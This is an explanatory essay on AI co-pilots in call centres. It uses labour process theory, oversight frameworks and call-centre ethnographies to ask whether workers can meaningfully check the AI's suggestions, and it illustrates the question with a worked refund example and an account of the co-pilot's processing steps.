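# AI co-pilots in call centres: worker discretion and human oversight

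## Call-centre work, discretion and human oversight

Call centre staff answer large volumes of customer calls and chats for a company or public body. Many call centres now give these workers a co-pilot, which is software that follows the conversation live and suggests a diagnosis, a reply or a next step, or drafts the record of the call afterwards. Unlike an AI agent, which conducts the conversation or carries out a task on its own, a co-pilot leaves a person talking to the customer. Companies often describe this person as the human who oversees the AI. How accurate that description is depends on the worker's discretion, meaning how much freedom they have in practice to decide what to say or do. Call centres had already reduced this discretion considerably before they adopted AI.

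### How an ordinary call centre runs

A routing system holds each incoming call in a queue, then passes it to a free worker who knows the product or language the customer chose from the menu. Workers do not pick their calls, and in a busy hour the next one arrives within seconds of the last. The screen shows the customer's account and usually a script, which may contain only a required greeting and a legal notice, or may set out every question in order.

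The same equipment logs how long each worker spends talking, waiting and typing. Managers use these logs to calculate the average handle time, which is the mean time a worker spends on a call, including the paperwork after it. They set targets for it because staffing costs depend on it almost directly. If the average rises from six minutes to six and a half, the same number of calls takes about 8 per cent more working time.

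Quality is harder to measure. Traditionally, a supervisor listens to a small sample of recorded calls and fills in a scorecard on whether the worker checked the customer's identity, followed the procedure and sounded polite. A worker who takes 60 calls a day for 20 days handles 1,200 in a month, so a supervisor who listens to five of them hears one in 240. Automated call scoring software can grade every recorded call for content, procedure, tone or emotion.

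Some companies employ their own call workers, while others hire a contractor, often abroad, under a contract that sets targets for waiting times and quality scores. This affects discretion because an in-house supervisor can at least call the colleague who wrote the refund policy, whereas a contractor's supervisor usually follows the client's policy and may have no power to make exceptions.

Researchers noticed early how closely call-centre equipment lets managers monitor workers. Fernie and Metcalf wrote in 1998 that "the possibilities for monitoring behaviour and measuring output are amazing to behold" (quoted in OnWork's *Call Centres*). In *You don't know what you've got till it's gone*, Ellis and Taylor (2006) traced how British Gas used call centres to tighten control and intensify work after privatisation. Ethnographers have argued ever since over how complete such control is in practice.

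### Buying time, getting work

Labour process theory studies how employers turn the working time they buy into work done, and how workers respond. It starts from the fact that an employment contract, unlike an order for headsets, does not specify exactly what the employer will get. Harry Braverman wrote in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that the employer buys only "the power to labor over an agreed period of time". The contract does not settle how many calls the worker takes in that time, or how patiently. In *Rediscovery of the Labour Process*, the sociologist Chris Smith calls the consequence a control imperative, meaning that the employer must find some way to settle how much effort the worker makes, though no method ever works completely.

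Braverman argued that managers deal with the problem by separating conception from execution (planning from doing). His main example is Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". Machinists at the time decided for themselves how to cut a piece of metal, and Taylor counted twelve variables in lathe work alone, including the hardness of the metal and the depth of the cut. He ran experiments for twenty-six years, condensed the results into a special slide rule, and required machinists to follow the resulting instructions instead of their own experience. A screen that shows a call worker what to say next is similar, but the likeness is limited because Taylor's machinists had to follow the instructions, while call workers are usually free, at least on paper, to ignore a co-pilot's suggestions.

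Other writers doubted that employers always want such tight control. Andrew Friedman, in *Industry and Labour* (1977), described an alternative strategy, responsible autonomy, in which managers give workers latitude and count on them to use it in the firm's interest. Smith similarly notes that rigid control is expensive and can backfire, especially with skilled staff. Richard Edwards, in *Contested Terrain* (1979), distinguished a foreman's personal orders, which a worker can dispute, from technical control, which the employer builds into the equipment, as when an assembly line sets the pace for everyone along it. Callaghan and Thompson, in *Edwards revisited*, applied this idea to Telebank, a British call centre, and argued that management there had developed a new form of structural control. A routing system that delivers the next call the moment a worker is free sets the pace of work much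 as an assembly line does.

These theories are not enough to show that every co-pilot is an instrument of control. *The forces of production, lean production and management* recounts fieldwork in US factories by a researcher whose expectations came from Braverman and Edwards, but who found that managers in general gave labour control little attention. Krzywdzinski (2026), in *Automation and Work Through a Qualitative Lens*, reviewed 77 case studies and ethnographies and found no universal trend towards either less or more skilled work; much depended on what managers wanted and on whether workers had a say in the design. He concludes that clerical and service workers tend to fare worst, but the evidence for service and sales staff is thin. Three studies recorded simpler tasks after automation, two more complex tasks, and two no clear change.

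### Discretion on paper and in practice

A worker has formal discretion when the rules allow her to ignore a co-pilot's suggestion, and effective discretion when she can do so in time and without penalty. Companies tend to report formal discretion because they can create it with one sentence in a policy.

Workers may have the authority to override an algorithm but little practical ability to use that authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a case from outside call centres in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. The service's advisers were allowed to reject or change the algorithm's result, but they had excessive workloads, too little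 training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The EDPS concludes that the advisers could not intervene meaningfully despite their formal role.

Braverman wrote that the job-enrichment schemes of the early 1970s gave workers "the illusion of making decisions by choosing among fixed and limited alternatives". A chat window with three ready-made replies and an empty text box comes close to this if the time target leaves workers no time to type their own. When the replies are good and the worker has a minute to spare, the same window saves effort without reducing the worker's discretion.

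Workers can also have more discretion in practice than the formal rules give them. Krzywdzinski describes a Swedish insurance company where staff had long swapped files informally when a colleague was absent or needed help. A new scheduling system assigned each task to one person and prevented others from working on it. Productivity fell once staff lost this flexibility, and management eventually assigned tasks to whole teams and let them divide the work manually.

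### Two loops

"Human oversight" in a call centre can refer to two separate activities. In the advice loop, the call worker checks the co-pilot's suggestions before they reach the customer, who is harmed if a suggestion is bad. In the scoring loop, software grades the worker, who is harmed if the grade is bad, and a manager checks the grade before it affects pay, coaching or dismissal.

Companies and critics both conflate human review of the AI's suggestions with human review of workers' scores. A manager can review every disputed score without checking any of the advice customers received, and a worker who is free to rewrite every suggestion may still have no way to contest her own score.

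In practice, companies often use the same data to support workers and to monitor them. Krzywdzinski reports a study by Monod and colleagues of an AI assistant that a company had planned as support for its salespeople. As managers used it, they learned that its data on the sales process also let them watch individual performance more closely and automate parts of the job. The salespeople grew dissatisfied and resisted. A call-centre co-pilot holds the same kind of data, since it has the call transcript, its own suggestions and a record of which ones the worker used.

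### What makes oversight meaningful

The EDPS calls oversight meaningful when it amounts to "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions", rather than a formality or a symbolic gesture. It reserves "effective" for involvement that tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats the two words as synonyms, and the difference matters little for a call centre. Either way, the person must be able to detect and correct the AI's errors, so that the result is better than it would have been without her.

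Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and psychologists, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They then ask what a person needs in order to avert a risk reliably, and arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant change to the system or to its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would avert the risk.
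- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the overseeing properly.

Working conditions can destroy a person's self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a monitoring job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accordingly links self-control to autonomy and a stimulating task. Intentions also depend partly on the job. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflict when the person who oversees a system also uses it to make her own decisions. The call worker faces this conflict because she relies on the co-pilot to get through the queue and is also supposed to be on guard against it.

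Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and that effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. It follows that a company that denies its workers the power or the knowledge to correct the AI cannot fairly blame them when it goes wrong. The EDPS likewise warns against using the human as a scapegoat for a badly designed system. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility is a separate matter.

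Both works deal mainly with weightier decisions than a customer service call, such as hiring, welfare and policing, and the EDPS says that it offers no legal interpretation. Sterz and colleagues do allow for this, since they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and expect the amount of knowledge or power that suffices to vary with the setting. For everyday use in a call centre, the two accounts come down to six plain tests:

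1. Evidence: the person sees something that bears on the case besides the AI's own output.
2. Skill: the person knows enough to judge that evidence.
3. Time: the person has long enough to look and think before the output takes effect.
4. Authority: the rules let the person reject or change the output.
5. No penalty: disagreeing does not cost the person pay, marks or standing.
6. Effect: when the person disagrees, the outcome changes.

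Epistemic access consists mostly of evidence and skill, and causal power mostly of authority and effect. Skill and authority need separate tests because having one does not guarantee the other. Smith cites survey research in which workers' skills rose without a matching gain in their influence over the job. The penalty test is based on a point in both works, that people who fear the consequences of an override are more likely to let a wrong output stand. Some stubborn workers will sometimes override even when they expect to be penalised, but companies should not rely on this as a safeguard.

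A person may pass all six tests and still not care, or care about something else. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI without that design. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

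### One refund call

Suppose a customer rings a retailer on 5 April to return a £60 pair of headphones. He ordered them on 1 March, and they arrived on 9 March. The retailer accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. The co-pilot counts from the order date, gets 35 days, and suggests that the worker decline the refund and offer a voucher. Counting from delivery gives 27 days, so the retailer owes him a refund.

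If the screen shows only the order date and the verdict, the worker can check the verdict only against the customer's remark that the parcel came late. A link to the courier's record would pass the evidence test, but an explanation from the co-pilot would not, because "the order is 35 days old" is true and clear but irrelevant. The EDPS cites an experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong treatment recommendations reduced accuracy most when they came with a simple, readable explanation. The worker also has to know that the 30 days run from delivery, which a recruit who learned the job using the co-pilot may never have had to learn.

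Checking also takes time. Finding the courier's record takes, say, ninety seconds, and the target for a call is six minutes. One slow call hardly moves a monthly average, but a worker who checked every suggestion this way would run a quarter over target, so she will check only those that look odd to her. That may be a sensible policy, but it will miss this error unless something in the call makes her suspicious.

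Suppose she does look and sees the mistake. She has authority if the rules let her approve a £60 refund herself. If a supervisor has to enter a code first, the supervisor is overseeing the AI, and the six tests apply to the supervisor. The penalty for overriding the AI may be slight, such as having to give her reasons on a form. Sterz and colleagues suggest that even this can deter people who know the output is wrong but doubt that they can justify the override. Reducing her bonus with every refund would deter many more people.

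The worker approves the refund, but overnight the finance system applies the same faulty rule and cancels it. Sterz and colleagues call a choice like hers a pseudo-option because it only seems to influence the result. Such choices may also make the person less attentive. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the drone's crash. The finding is about what participants felt and doesn't show how well they would catch an error, but a worker who has seen her refunds cancelled has little reason to check courier records.

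If the parcel had arrived on 3 March, 33 days would have passed and the refusal would have been right. A worker who opened the record, counted the days and agreed with the co-pilot would have exercised as much oversight as one who overrode it. Rubber-stamping means approving an output without making a judgment that could have led to a different result, and a high rate of agreement is not enough to tell whether workers are doing this. The EDPS notes that Spanish police followed the recommendations of a domestic-violence risk system in 95 per cent of cases, which could be because the system was good or because officers were not exercising judgment.

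The scoring loop starts the next morning, when the software gives the refund call 62 out of 100 because the worker skipped the voucher offer and ran over time. Her manager can listen to the recording, open the delivery record and restore the points, or accept the score and move on to the next one. The customer's refund is unaffected either way. But if the score stands, the worker will have a reason not to use the same evidence and authority the next time a wrong refusal appears on her screen.

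## What earlier studies found about control and judgment in call centres

Since the late 1990s, researchers have studied how real call workers cope with pressures similar to those in the invented refund call. The software in those workplaces was much simpler than a co-pilot. It delivered calls, timed them, displayed scripts and looked up prewritten answers. Even so, researchers disagreed sharply about how much it left for workers to decide, partly because they studied different parts of the job.

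### The electronic panopticon

The strongest claim came from Sue Fernie and David Metcalf of the London School of Economics, in a 1997 paper on payment systems in what they called "the new sweatshops". They thought the assembly line, for all its reputation as a tyranny, was "but a Sunday school picnic" next to the power that managers gained from computer telephony (quoted in Woodcock's *Artificial intelligence at work*, 2022). Their model was the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates can never tell whether the guard at the centre is watching them, and so behave as if he always is. Bentham thought the design would also suit any workshop that paid people by time. In a call centre, a supervisor may be listening to any call, though not to all of them. The recordings are also kept, so, as Woodcock points out, a manager can punish a mistake long after the worker has forgotten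 the call.

Phil Taylor and Peter Bain replied in 1999 that a prison is a poor model for a workplace. They didn't think call-centre work was relaxed, and described how it felt as "an assembly line in the head", but they argued that employers, unlike jailers, need commitment from the people they supervise. A call worker who reads the script in a flat voice has followed the rules but may lose the sale.

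Taylor and Bain also pointed out that measurements have no effect until somebody acts on them. No electronic system of the time could call a worker in for coaching or tell her what was wrong with the way she had spoken to a customer, so call centres needed supervisors. They accepted that the combination of measurement and supervision was new, but called it "an unprecedented level of attempted control", without claiming that the attempt fully succeeded. *Entrapped by the 'electronic panopticon'?* (Bain and Taylor, 2000) argues against the idea that the technology had made supervisors' power perfect, using evidence of employee resistance in a telecommunications call centre.

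Hastings and MacKinnon (2017), in *Re-embedding agency at the workplace scale*, recount Kate Mulholland's study of an Irish call centre where workers resisted by faking sales, which they called "slammin'", and reclaiming working time, which they called "scammin'". They also list Callaghan and Thompson's research among the studies in which workers kept up their own practices despite technical control.

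Woodcock (2015) built on Taylor and Bain's idea in a doctoral thesis based on ethnographic fieldwork in a call centre. His later article describes a British call centre where managers treated the numbers as beyond debate when they rewarded or disciplined workers. They also relied on one-to-one meetings, coaching and motivational "buzz sessions" to get people to work harder. Some of the harshest control did not involve software. One interviewee recalled a ban on hanging coats on chairs and managers who chased workers into the toilets because the workers had their phones with them, and said that "all these things you can do with or without the computers".

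Edwards, who developed the idea of technical control, divided any system of control into direction (telling workers what to do), evaluation (assessing how they did it) and discipline (getting them to comply). Call-centre equipment took over much of the direction and supplied most of the data for evaluation. Discipline still depended heavily on supervisors, and Fernie and Metcalf's account is weakest on this point.

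However, the panopticon dispute was mostly about whether managers could get all the work they had paid for, whereas oversight depends on whether the worker can change what the customer is told. A worker who fakes a sale has evaded the performance measures without helping the customer. And a worker who feels watched all day may still decide which of two remedies suits a caller. Evidence of resistance is therefore weak evidence that workers could correct a wrong answer.

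### Standard procedures and individual callers

A 1998 article by Stephen Frenkel and co-authors dealt more directly with the content of calls, describing call centres as "mass customised bureaucracies". Managers want standard procedures because these are cheap and consistent, but they also want each customer to feel treated as an individual. These aims conflict whenever a caller's problem is unusual, and the call worker has to reconcile them while the caller waits.

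How much discretion workers have varies from one call centre to another, and even within one. In *Work organization, control and the experience of work in call centres*, Taylor, Mulvey and colleagues compared nine workflows in two call centres, one of which belonged to an established financial company. They rejected the idea that every call centre mixes routine and customised service in the same way. They also doubted optimistic accounts of how much say workers had over how their work was organised.

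Hastings and MacKinnon's own study helps explain some of the variation. They interviewed 69 people, mainly call workers, at three call centres in Glasgow, where the industry provided about 12 per cent of all jobs in 2011. They also visited repeatedly to watch the work.

| | Gov-Tel | Game-Tel | Sales-Com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Inbound calls to the local authority | Technical support for computer games and IT | Outbound sales for various clients |
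| Number of workers | 130 | 35 | 100 |
| Union | Yes | No | No |
| Staff turnover | 14% | 26% | 40% |

Game-Tel needed people who spoke foreign languages, and few lived locally. A manager admitted that the centre kept even poor performers if it needed their language, because replacing them meant paying a recruitment fee and spending weeks on training. Workers chose their own teams, wore what they liked and played computer games between calls. Managers found it hard to tighten control in busy periods, and when they tried, workers left.

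Gov-Tel employed many older workers, including men who had transferred from other council departments. Managers valued their loyalty, their knowledge of the city and their rapport with callers, and put up with a lot of shouting and swearing off the phone. Both Gov-Tel and Game-Tel looked at attendance and timekeeping, and put little weight on quality targets or the number of calls a worker took. One manager said the aim was to make the operation "less like a call centre".

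Sales-Com was stricter about results and relied on prizes and bonuses. Its managers had difficulty with experienced telesales workers, many of whom had fixed views on how to conduct a sale, so they preferred young recruits with few qualifications. Such hiring reduces discretion in a way that would not appear in software logs, since recruits who have never learned another method are unlikely to question the one on the screen.

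Hastings and MacKinnon conclude that managers and workers produce control together, and that managers tolerate habits when stamping them out would cause too many problems. That fits their evidence, though most of it concerns language, dress and pace, and much less concerns what workers told customers. They also found that workers had more influence over everyday habits than over promotion or who got the best work. The Glasgow findings suggest that a worker's freedom to depart from a procedure depends partly on how hard she would be to replace. If so, two call centres could install the same co-pilot under the same written policy and end up with different amounts of oversight.

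Some workers accept less discretion willingly. Hastings and MacKinnon cite research by Nyberg and Sewell in which call workers put up with surveillance and tighter rules partly because these protected them when customers complained. If a call is recorded, a worker can prove that she followed the approved procedure. A co-pilot's suggestion could offer similar protection, which would give her a reason to send it even if she had doubts.

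### What a routine call involves

Whalen, Whalen and Henderson (2002), in *Improvisational choreography in teleservice work*, complained that most research on call centres discussed the work without examining it. They filmed sales representatives at the supply order centre of a large office-equipment company in the south-western United States, then reviewed the recordings with them. Their article draws on the work of five representatives and analyses one ten-minute call in detail.

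A man from a school board in New York rings to ask for prices on ink and cartridges for two copiers. The representative asks for a serial number or customer number, because the software will not let him record anything until he enters one. The caller has only a contract number. The representative uses another school-board customer's account number from a paper list beside his monitor, since all school-board customers pay the same prices.

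The representative has written the caller's first name and both copier models on a notepad, because the software has no field for the name and room for only one model. While he reads out the prices for the first copier, he turns the pages of a paper guide with his left hand to find the reorder number for the second, and keeps a finger of his right hand on the notepad to be sure of the model. He is right-handed but has taught himself to use the mouse with his left hand so that his right is free to type and write. To the customer, he just sounds unhurried and seems to know all the prices. The representatives had designed the guide themselves, and everyone the researchers observed used the paper copy rather than the online one.

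Whalen and colleagues argue that such a call is routine only because the representative makes it so, and that the work is something of a craft. By this they mean work that can go wrong at any point and whose quality depends on the worker's judgment, dexterity and care. They accept that other call centres may be more like an assembly line. The one they studied was fairly relaxed. It paid salaries and team commission and did not rigidly enforce call times, so the representatives had more room to develop their own methods than many call workers do.

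Most of the skill in this call is dexterity and timing. The representative has no reason to doubt the prices on his screen, and he doesn't check them. He exercises judgment most clearly when he borrows an account number. The software requires one, the caller doesn't have his, and the representative knows enough about the company's pricing to choose a substitute that will give the right answer. A new recruit following the same procedure might have told the caller to find his number and ring back.

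### Expert systems on the helpline

The closest forerunner of the co-pilot is the expert system, a program that stores specialists' knowledge, usually as rules or past cases, and uses it to work towards a diagnosis. Whalen and Vinkhuyzen (2000), in *Expert systems in (inter)action*, studied the use of such systems to diagnose faults in copiers and similar machines over the telephone. Much as in an assisted call today, a person handled the conversation while software supplied the technical knowledge.

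Whalen and Vinkhuyzen thought designers were wrong to start by dividing the work between people and machines. Developers spoke of "coupling" human intelligence with machine power, and they treated this as a matter of deciding which functions should go to the program and which to the person. Many hoped to put most or all of the necessary knowledge into the program, so that the user would only have to enter data and retrieve results. Whalen and Vinkhuyzen argued that people and machines work in fundamentally different ways, and that the harder problem is to build tools that take account of this.

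Data entry can be one of the hardest parts of diagnosing a problem on a helpline. O'Neill, Castellani and colleagues show why in *Diagnosing machine problems on the phone*. They spent three weeks in a European call centre where workers helped customers with faulty copiers and printers. The workers had a searchable knowledge base of faults and solutions, which was less ambitious than a full expert system but followed a similar plan. The worker was supposed to enter the customer's problem, pick the matching case from the results and take the customer through the suggested solutions in order.

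Suppose a caller says that the copier keeps eating his paper. The knowledge base uses technical terms, so the worker has to turn his complaint into a search that will find something. She needs to know whether he was copying from the glass or through the document feeder, which he may not think to mention. She may ask how heavy the paper is, which is relevant and also gives her time to search while he answers. The results may include damp paper, a scrap stuck inside the machine and a dirty sensor. She often can't tell which is the cause until one of the remedies works.

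She also has to judge what the caller tells her. If he says he has already checked for stuck paper, he may have checked only one of the places where it could be. O'Neill and colleagues saw workers ask customers to repeat such steps, sometimes adding a new one, such as cleaning the sensors, to reduce friction. Then she has to explain where the sensors are to someone who may have put the phone down in another room to reach the machine. Instructions about which door to open, or the relative position of parts, regularly caused confusion.

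The designers' plan left most of this out. The knowledge base could record that a dirty sensor causes jams, but the worker had to recognise that a complaint about eaten paper could mean a dirty sensor, decide whether to believe that the customer had checked it, and explain the remedy in words he could follow. She also needed technical knowledge to see which result was relevant. The workers who got the most out of the knowledge base therefore already knew a fair amount about copiers, whereas some designers had expected its users to be mere data-entry clerks.

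Workers also used the knowledge base in ways its designers had not intended. Some stopped at the list of cases or solutions and used it to remind themselves what to ask. Others diagnosed the fault themselves and opened the knowledge base afterwards to get the solution's code for the record. In a simple usage log, this second group would appear to have relied on the software for the diagnosis. Counting how often workers open a co-pilot or record its answer could overstate its influence in the same way.

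Managers can overlook this expertise as easily as designers do. For *How can I help you today?*, Szymanski, Plurkowski and colleagues studied staff turnover at two outsourced call centres. The managers at first saw no need to ask the workers anything, because they believed they already knew how the operation ran from financial analyses and employee surveys. They began to see the value of workers' input only after the researchers showed them examples of how complex and stressful the calls were.

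Xerox changed its approach when it had a similar problem with its field technicians, who repair copiers on customers' premises. Whalen and Bobrow (2011), in *Communal knowledge sharing*, recount that the company's researchers first built an expert system for the technicians' laptops. When the researchers observed the technicians at work, they found that the technicians needed little help with known faults. The technicians wanted help with faults that no standard solution seemed to fix, and they often invented their own solutions for these.

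The project became Eureka, a database of technicians' own tips, which Brown and Duguid (2000) describe in *Balancing Act*. A technician submitted a tip to a local expert and the two refined it. Other technicians and engineers then reviewed it, removed duplicates and settled disputes before anyone else could see it. The technicians turned down an offer of payment because they feared it would encourage quantity over quality, and asked for their names on the tips instead. By 2000 the database held about 30,000 records, and Brown and Duguid report an estimated saving of $100 million. In one case, an engineer in Brazil was about to replace a machine worth about $40,000 when he found a tip from Montreal and replaced a 50-cent fuse instead.

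Brown was Xerox's chief scientist, so the savings figure deserves some caution, and a technician standing in front of a machine has advantages that a call worker lacks. But Eureka let workers correct the source as well as the answer in front of them, which the helpline's knowledge base apparently did not. In the refund example, a worker who spots the wrong date can help one customer, but getting the rule corrected would also help everyone who rang later.

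### When the worker only chooses recordings

Telemarketing with pre-recorded clips, sometimes called soundboard calling, is about as scripted as a call can be while a person still handles it. The worker listens to the customer and presses keys to play recorded phrases, such as a greeting, a price or a reply to a common objection. In the strictest version, the customer hears only recordings.

She still needs some judgment to understand what the person means, choose the clip that fits best and play it at the right moment. She can also decline to play a clip that would mislead him. But suppose he asks whether a warranty covers water damage, and the nearest clip says it covers "all common faults". She may know that water damage is excluded but have no key for telling him so, though she can play something vague or end the call.

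On the six tests, the soundboard operator has evidence and skill but very little authority, because her only real power is to withhold a wrong answer. That power is useful when the alternative is a false promise. The copier helpline's workers had much more authority, since they could ignore the knowledge base and explain the remedy in their own words. A chat worker whose co-pilot disabled the text box would be in much the same position as the soundboard operator.

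### What changes when software composes the answer

Woodcock (2022) argues that AI extends the older history of control at work. He recommends asking whether a tool directs, evaluates or disciplines workers, and who acts on its output. The article is conceptual and draws on his fieldwork in call centres and with riders for the delivery company Deliveroo, so it does not test how a co-pilot affects a call. Its most useful comparison is with Deliveroo, which replaced supervisors with automated decisions. This worked most of the time, but when riders went on strike, the company could do little except offer more money per delivery.

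The continuity is real, but one of Woodcock's examples is dated. He contrasted automated decisions about shifts, which plainly affect workers, with autocomplete in emails, which he thought unlikely to alter the balance of power at work. A co-pilot that drafts whole replies is autocomplete on a larger scale, and it affects the part of the job that older scripts left to the worker.

The earlier studies support the view that scripts and databases narrowed call workers' discretion without removing it, because callers kept bringing problems that the prepared material did not fit. The best evidence is the detailed observation of the school-board call and the copier helpline, but it covers only a small part of the industry. Both studies concern office machines, and Xerox backed both because it made such machines and wanted better tools for supporting them. The research on banking, telecommunications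 and council call centres covers more typical work but contains less detail about how workers arrived at their answers.

Workers may find it harder to see when their judgment is needed with a co-pilot than with a fixed script. When a script doesn't fit a caller's problem, the worker can usually tell, because the next line makes no sense as a reply to what the caller has just said. A co-pilot can use the caller's own words and details in its answer. In the refund call, it could produce a polite, specific refusal that mentions the headphones, the order date and the 30-day limit but is still wrong, and the worker couldn't tell from the wording that she needed to step in.

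Older software also made workers do things that probably helped them catch errors. The sales representative had to build sentences out of columns of numbers, and the helpline worker had to understand a remedy well enough to explain it. A worker can read out a co-pilot's finished sentence without understanding it. This may be a great relief on a busy day, but she loses a chance to notice an error.

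Taylor and Bain's point about supervision also needs revising, because automated call scoring can now attempt to identify what was wrong with a worker's side of a conversation, and give her that feedback, without a supervisor having to listen first. A manager may still have to decide what to do about the result.

A company can review a script or knowledge-base entry once and then use it thousands of times. Similarly, several reviewers checked Eureka's tips before a technician in another country could rely on them. But a co-pilot may write a new answer for each caller, so the call worker may be the first person to read it, with a few seconds to decide whether it is right.

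## How a co-pilot shapes a call, step by step

Before a suggestion appears on the call worker's screen, the software transcribes what the caller says, guesses what they want, searches the company's documents and drafts a reply. Each step uses the output of the one before, so an early mistake can affect all the later steps. How easily the worker can catch a mistake depends on which step it started in.

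In a variation of the refund call, the co-pilot has no access to the courier's record and takes the delivery date from what the customer says. The headphones still arrived on 9 March, and he still rings on 5 April, within the 30 days that the retailer allows from delivery.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Possible error | What the worker can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | The customer's voice | "They came on the ninth" | "Fifth" instead of "ninth" | The transcript, and she heard him herself |
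| Purpose | The transcript | "Return an item" | He wants a repair | A label, in some products |
| Search | A query built from the conversation | Passages from the returns policy | The wrong policy | Often a title or a link |
| Drafting | The query and the passages | A suggested reply | A misquoted rule | The reply, and the source if she opens it |
| Display | One or more suggestions | What she says or sends | A better answer missing from the list | Only what made the list |
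| Record | The whole conversation | A summary or a filled-in form | A wrong or missing detail | The draft, before she saves it |

*Create AI agents in Amazon Connect*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes the middle steps in much the same order. Products differ in how much of this process they show the worker.

### Speech into text

Developers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. A missing "the" counts as much as a wrong digit, so Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceCodeBench*, checked whether transcripts preserved the details that other software would need, such as account numbers, dates and addresses. They tested 19 systems on 300 recordings of people reading out workplace messages. The system with the lowest word error rate, 4.3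 per cent, got every such detail right in half of the recordings, and the highest share any system achieved was 69 per cent. The systems made far more errors on postal and email addresses than on plain numbers and dates.

The speakers dictated carefully, and the systems had no customer list to check names against, so a real call centre could do better or worse. *Auto Review* (Qamar, Raghuvanshi and colleagues, 2025) examines 9,456 phone calls from 2024 in which an AI system rang health insurers to ask about patients' cover. The details captured during the calls had the wrong group number in about 10 per cent of cases, the wrong name for the insurer's representative in 11 per cent and the wrong reference number in 13 per cent. Often a long number had gained or lost a digit, which is hard to spot because the result still looks like a reference number.

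Many calls depend on several details. *τ-Elicitation* (2026) tested AI agents that collect information by voice. In calls involving three details, the agents got three-quarters of the details right, but they got all three right in only 53 per cent of those calls.

A call worker can check the transcript against what she heard the customer say, which these systems could not do. If he says "ninth" and the transcript shows "fifth", she may notice, provided she is looking at the transcript and remembers what he said. But the transcript is most useful for details she missed or has forgotten, and she can't check those against her memory.

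Workers at a Chinese power company relied on their transcripts in this way. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) spent a week at the company's call centre and interviewed 13 call workers for *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant in an Organization's Call Center*. One said he couldn't always remember the address a customer had given, so he scrolled up to find it in the transcript, which he "really can't do without". When his headset failed and he couldn't hear a customer, he continued the call by reading the transcript. Others valued the transcript when customers gave details too fast to type.

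The same workers knew that it often failed on Cantonese and strong accents, confused words that sound alike, and broke phone numbers into fragments, so they had to type the numbers in themselves. On calls of more than half an hour, it might stop transcribing after the first 10 or 15 minutes. A wrong but plausible word is much easier to miss than a transcript that stops, and the interviews could reveal only the errors that workers had noticed.

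### The caller's purpose

Next, the software sorts the call by purpose, which vendors call detecting the customer's intent. In AWS's standard set-up for automatic answers, the screen lists possible purposes, and the software looks for an answer once the worker picks one. Checking the purpose takes her little effort, since she can compare a short label with what the caller has just said. Google Cloud's *Proactive generative knowledge assist* describes a more automatic design, in which the software chooses a main search query from the conversation and runs it without waiting for her. The software also offers other queries alongside the answer in case she needs them.

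If the software misidentifies the purpose of the call, its suggestion may be a good answer to a different question. Suppose the customer wants to return the headphones because one side has gone silent. Software that labels the call "return an item" may find the 30-day rule for people who have changed their minds, when the retailer has a separate policy for faulty goods. The reply would quote the rule accurately, so it would match the returns page if a worker checked.

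The best-known failure of this kind happened at HomeServe USA, which sells home-repair plans. *AI in the Workplace Is Already Here* (Bannon, *Wall Street Journal*, 18 February 2023) describes it. HomeServe's system, Charlie, worked as an AI agent that answered callers, routed them and booked repairs. It also worked as a co-pilot that showed call workers on screen why a customer was ringing. It wrongly indicated to Johnathan Bragg, a salesman in Chattanooga, that a caller wanted to enrol in a repair plan. The man's water pipe had burst, and he was furious and already waiting for a repair. Bragg opened with the line Charlie supplied, "I see you're trying to enroll", and the man exploded with rage.

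Bannon doesn't say which step failed. Charlie may have transcribed the man wrongly, or transcribed him correctly and chosen the wrong purpose for the call. HomeServe's British version made the first kind of error, transcribing "leak" as "lake" when callers had British accents, so it routinely failed to send them to the water-line repair department until programmers found the cause. The two errors would have looked the same to Bragg, because he saw only Charlie's conclusion.

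He was also unusually skilled. By his own account, he had been in the top tenth of HomeServe's 432 salespeople in 11 of the previous 12 months, and he credited his success to listening. His skill didn't help here because he had to speak before he had heard the caller. On the six tests for oversight, he had the skill but lacked evidence. He could have asked an open question instead, though this would have taken some of the time the system was meant to save. HomeServe said that Charlie's routing had cut average handle time by 36 seconds, or more than 10 per cent. Bannon also reports that Charlie required workers to say certain words and penalised them if they didn't, but she doesn't say whether this greeting was among them.

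The anecdote is nearly four years old, and speech recognition and language models have improved a great deal since. But workers still receive the caller's purpose in advance, and they may welcome it when it is correct. Carrier Management (2025) quotes Armen Kirakosian, a call worker in Athens who often has a full customer profile in front of him and may know the problem before he says hello. He remembers searching through menus and writing notes by hand, and says AI has "taken [the] robot out of us".

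### The search

Most current co-pilots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches the company's documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. The query usually contains more than the caller's last sentence. Google's tool adds details from the conversation as context, so in the refund call it might add "delivery date: 5 March". According to Google Cloud's *Generative knowledge assist*, the software may also reword a query before searching, unless the company asks for an exact search.

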